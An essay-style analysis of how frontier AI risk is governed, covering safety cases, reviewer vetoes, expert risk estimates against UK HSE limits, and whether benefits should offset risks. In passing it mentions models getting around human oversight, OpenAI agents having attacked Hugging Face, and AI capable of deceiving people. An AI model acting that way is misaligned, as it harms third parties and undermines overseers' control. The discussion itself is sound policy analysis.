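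California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further and asks signatories to decide which risks are acceptable and not to proceed with a model that fails their criteria. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, largely follows California's approach and takes effect in January 2027. None of these rules sets a maximum probability of catastrophe or a number of lives saved that would offset a given risk. Developers largely set their own criteria for tolerable risk, so whether benefits may offset risks is mainly up to each company.

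OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses California's "catastrophic" risks and the EU's "systemic" risks together. It covers models that OpenAI has released and some internal uses, where a model might get around human oversight. When OpenAI (2026) announced the framework in May 2026, it said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its approach and included practices that went beyond the law. A company can usually change such practices itself, as the policies about less careful rivals show.

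In September 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI made a proposal much closer to a burden of proof. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. Ideally these would be full safety cases, though OpenAI accepts that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

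According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone outside the team that prepares a safety case must look for flaws in it and write a dissenting report, and the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the training run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time, training pauses automatically.

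The veto favours caution because any one reviewer can stop a run, while approval must be unanimous. Suppose there are three reviewers, and each has an independent 10% chance of misjudging any run. All three would approve a dangerous run 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the time, or 0.1%. At least one would block a safe run 1 − 0.9³ of the time, or about 27%. If they voted by majority instead, they would approve a dangerous run and block a safe one equally often, about 2.8% of the time. The veto therefore causes many more needless delays than majority voting but prevents a few more dangerous runs.

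Benefits have no obvious place in such a procedure, since a safety case is an argument about risk. A model's ability to design cancer drugs would not show that it was unlikely to escape. But benefits could still affect how reviewers interpret "acceptably", if they tolerated greater danger from a model they expected to do more good. To rule this out, the company would have to set the safety standard before anyone considered what the model was for.

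The proposal is also narrow. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover only training by reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. However, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that by November 2026 the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to each new stage, including deployment. OpenAI acknowledged that these requirements slowed its releases. The test at each stage is whether the protections are sufficient for what the model can do and access, so a useful model with weak protections would fail.

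### How far AI estimates lie from the usual limits

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts gave probabilities for harms of different sizes over the five years from late 2025. A harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something like democracy.

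The experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if companies and governments carried on as they were. They gave the highest figure, 21.5%, to AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or designing weapons. If everyone took practical, cost-effective precautions, they still put the chance above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24. Saeri and colleagues point out that many frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable.

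The British limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people is 1 in 5,000 a year. If the danger is the same each year, the estimate of a 21.5% chance over five years is about 4.7% a year, more than 200 times the limit. With precautions, the figure for dangerous capabilities falls to 12%, or about 2.5% a year, about 125 times the limit. Even 5% over five years would be about 50 times the limit.

The comparison exaggerates the gap, because a $100 billion loss counts as a catastrophe in the study even if nobody dies. Inequality and environmental harm were among the five risks that stayed above 10%, and the experts who rated them may not have been thinking of a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues also stress that the figures are averages of personal beliefs, and that 10% is a convenient reference point, not an objective threshold. The 24 probabilities also can't be added together, since one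 disaster might fall under several headings.

Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates for much deadlier events. Saeri and colleagues cite estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for AI killing more than 800 million people by 2030. Spread evenly over five years, these are between 1 in 50,000 and about 1 in 1,400 a year. The British limit of 1 in 5,000 a year falls within that range, but it applies to events that kill at least 50 people. If the tolerable frequency fell in proportion to the number of deaths, an event that killed 800 million people would be tolerable only once in 80 billion years, and even the lowest estimate would far exceed that limit.

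If the experts in the Delphi study are roughly right, the exact harm weight makes little difference to whether AI meets ordinary industrial limits. Even if the British limit were ten times looser, the risk from dangerous capabilities would still exceed it, with or without precautions. The asymmetry matters much more when a regulator must decide whether large benefits can justify exceeding the limit.

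### The case for letting a public rule take sides

One argument for including the asymmetry is that public rules already protect individuals from being sacrificed for a greater total benefit. HSE's "equity-based" approach starts from the idea that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. HSE uses it for the highest risks, partly because comparing costs with benefits alone would set no upper limit on the danger to one person. Suppose a factory makes a medicine that saves ten people a year, but its fumes give one neighbour a 1 in 100 chance of dying each year. The expected benefit is a thousand times larger than the expected harm, yet the factory breaks the limit. Foot's manufacturer, who exposes someone to deadly fumes to save many others, would break it too.

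This precedent shows that such a rule can work in a society whose members disagree about moral philosophy, but not that the rule is right. The factory could usually protect the neighbour by installing a filter or moving, and HSE allows for exceptional cases. Nobody yet knows of an equivalent to the filter for superintelligence, so a ceiling on AI risk could result in far more deaths than the industrial limits ever have.

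Another argument is that citizens could openly agree to the extra weight. HSE wrote its account of nuclear risk for the general public and published the comments it received. It said that the people who bear a risk should help decide whether it is tolerable, and left the final comparison of benefits with risks to Parliament and the public. The process also affected the figures. Michael Barnes, who led an inquiry into a proposed nuclear station at Hinkley Point, suggested a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for industry in general, but adopted his figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations.

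AI companies have begun to accept that they should not decide alone how to weigh AI's risks against its benefits. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI wrote that whether to proceed with AI systems that improve themselves without human help must depend on keeping human control and on "informed democratic choices" about benefits and risks. If both conditions are necessary, no vote about the benefits could override the requirement of human control, but voters could decide how much weight to give harms relative to forgone benefits. A vote in one country, however, would have little authority over people elsewhere.

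### Three objections to including the asymmetry

The rule hides a contested moral view in a technical number. A limit of 1 in 10,000 may contain a judgement that a death caused by AI counts as much as ten deaths from disease, but a citizen who reads the number may assume that scientists calculated it. People who reject that judgement can't challenge it if they don't know it is there.

The reply is that leaving out the weight would also be a moral choice. Counting all deaths equally gives imposed harm a weight of 1, which Quinn would reject as firmly as Rachels would reject a weight of 10. No limit can be neutral between them, so the remedy is to publish the moral judgement separately from the risk estimate. A regulator could say that its best estimate of the danger is 0.5%, that it gives imposed harm a weight of 10, and that a weight below 4 would have changed its decision. Citizens could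 then see whether a disagreement was about the evidence or about ethics.

Some proposed measures would make this harder. OpenAI wants to base its limits on AI abilities partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts how a text continues. InfoCom reports that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories, and that OpenAI's published scores come from internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Few voters could tell how much danger a particular score represented, or how much caution the company had built into it. OpenAI says society should decide how far superintelligence may surpass human intelligence, but voters would need a much plainer explanation of the choice.

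The rule may count caution twice, because risk assessors often build caution into their figures already. The Open University explains that an estimate of one in a million can be an upper bound, in which case the true risk is probably much lower and may be zero. Suppose the most likely value for a danger is 1 in 1,000, but an assessor reports an upper bound of 1 in 100. If a regulator then applies a harm weight of 10, it treats the danger as 1 in 10, a hundred times the most likely value. A demand for near-certain proof of safety could add a third layer of caution. HSE acknowledges that rules based on worst cases can systematically overestimate risks and lead to disproportionate costs.

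A regulator can largely avoid this problem by asking assessors for their best estimate and a range, then applying the harm weight itself. It may still be more cautious when the evidence is poor or a mistake would be permanent, as HSE is, but it should state that extra caution separately from the harm weight. The objection is weaker against the Delphi study than against a typical chemical assessment because the study's figures are average beliefs, not upper bounds, though Saeri and colleagues accept that biases may have inflated them.

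**The people AI would have saved are not represented in decisions about its risks.** A woman who will get cancer in 2035 doesn't know that she has a reason to attend a hearing about AI today. Regulators may also be unable to consider her interests. The UK's Health and Safety Executive notes that when it decides whether a railway should invest in safety, it cannot consider whether the National Health Service would make better use of the money. That decision belongs to the government. If an AI regulator's job were only to limit harm from AI, it would likewise have no reason to count the deaths from disease that its decisions allowed.

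Deaths that have already happened get much more attention than deaths from delayed benefits. After four young people died canoeing in Lyme Bay in 1993, ministers asked for proposals to license adventure activities. Such activities had caused few deaths, and Britain normally kept formal licensing for much more dangerous work, but the public wanted the controls and they became law. Nobody can name a patient who died because someone delayed a cure that doesn't exist yet, so public consultation alone is unlikely to correct the imbalance.

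The law can give these patients a representative. HSE already considers whether reducing one risk will increase another, as when a ban on a solvent leads factories to use a more dangerous one. The law could require an AI regulator to publish an estimate of the deaths that a halt would allow, hear from patients' groups, and decide every few years whether to renew the halt. These requirements would help patients most under a rule that let benefits count. Under an absolute ceiling on risk, the patients' evidence could not change the decision, however many patients there were.

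Potential victims of AI also have no say when companies make the decisions. Saeri and colleagues found that experts considered AI users and the wider public the most vulnerable to its risks, but gave the main responsibility for preventing harm to developers and governments. Under OpenAI's procedure, only senior staff of the company can veto a training run. A public regulator would have to listen to the people put at risk as well as those who could benefit, and could give extra weight to the objections of those at risk while still hearing the others.
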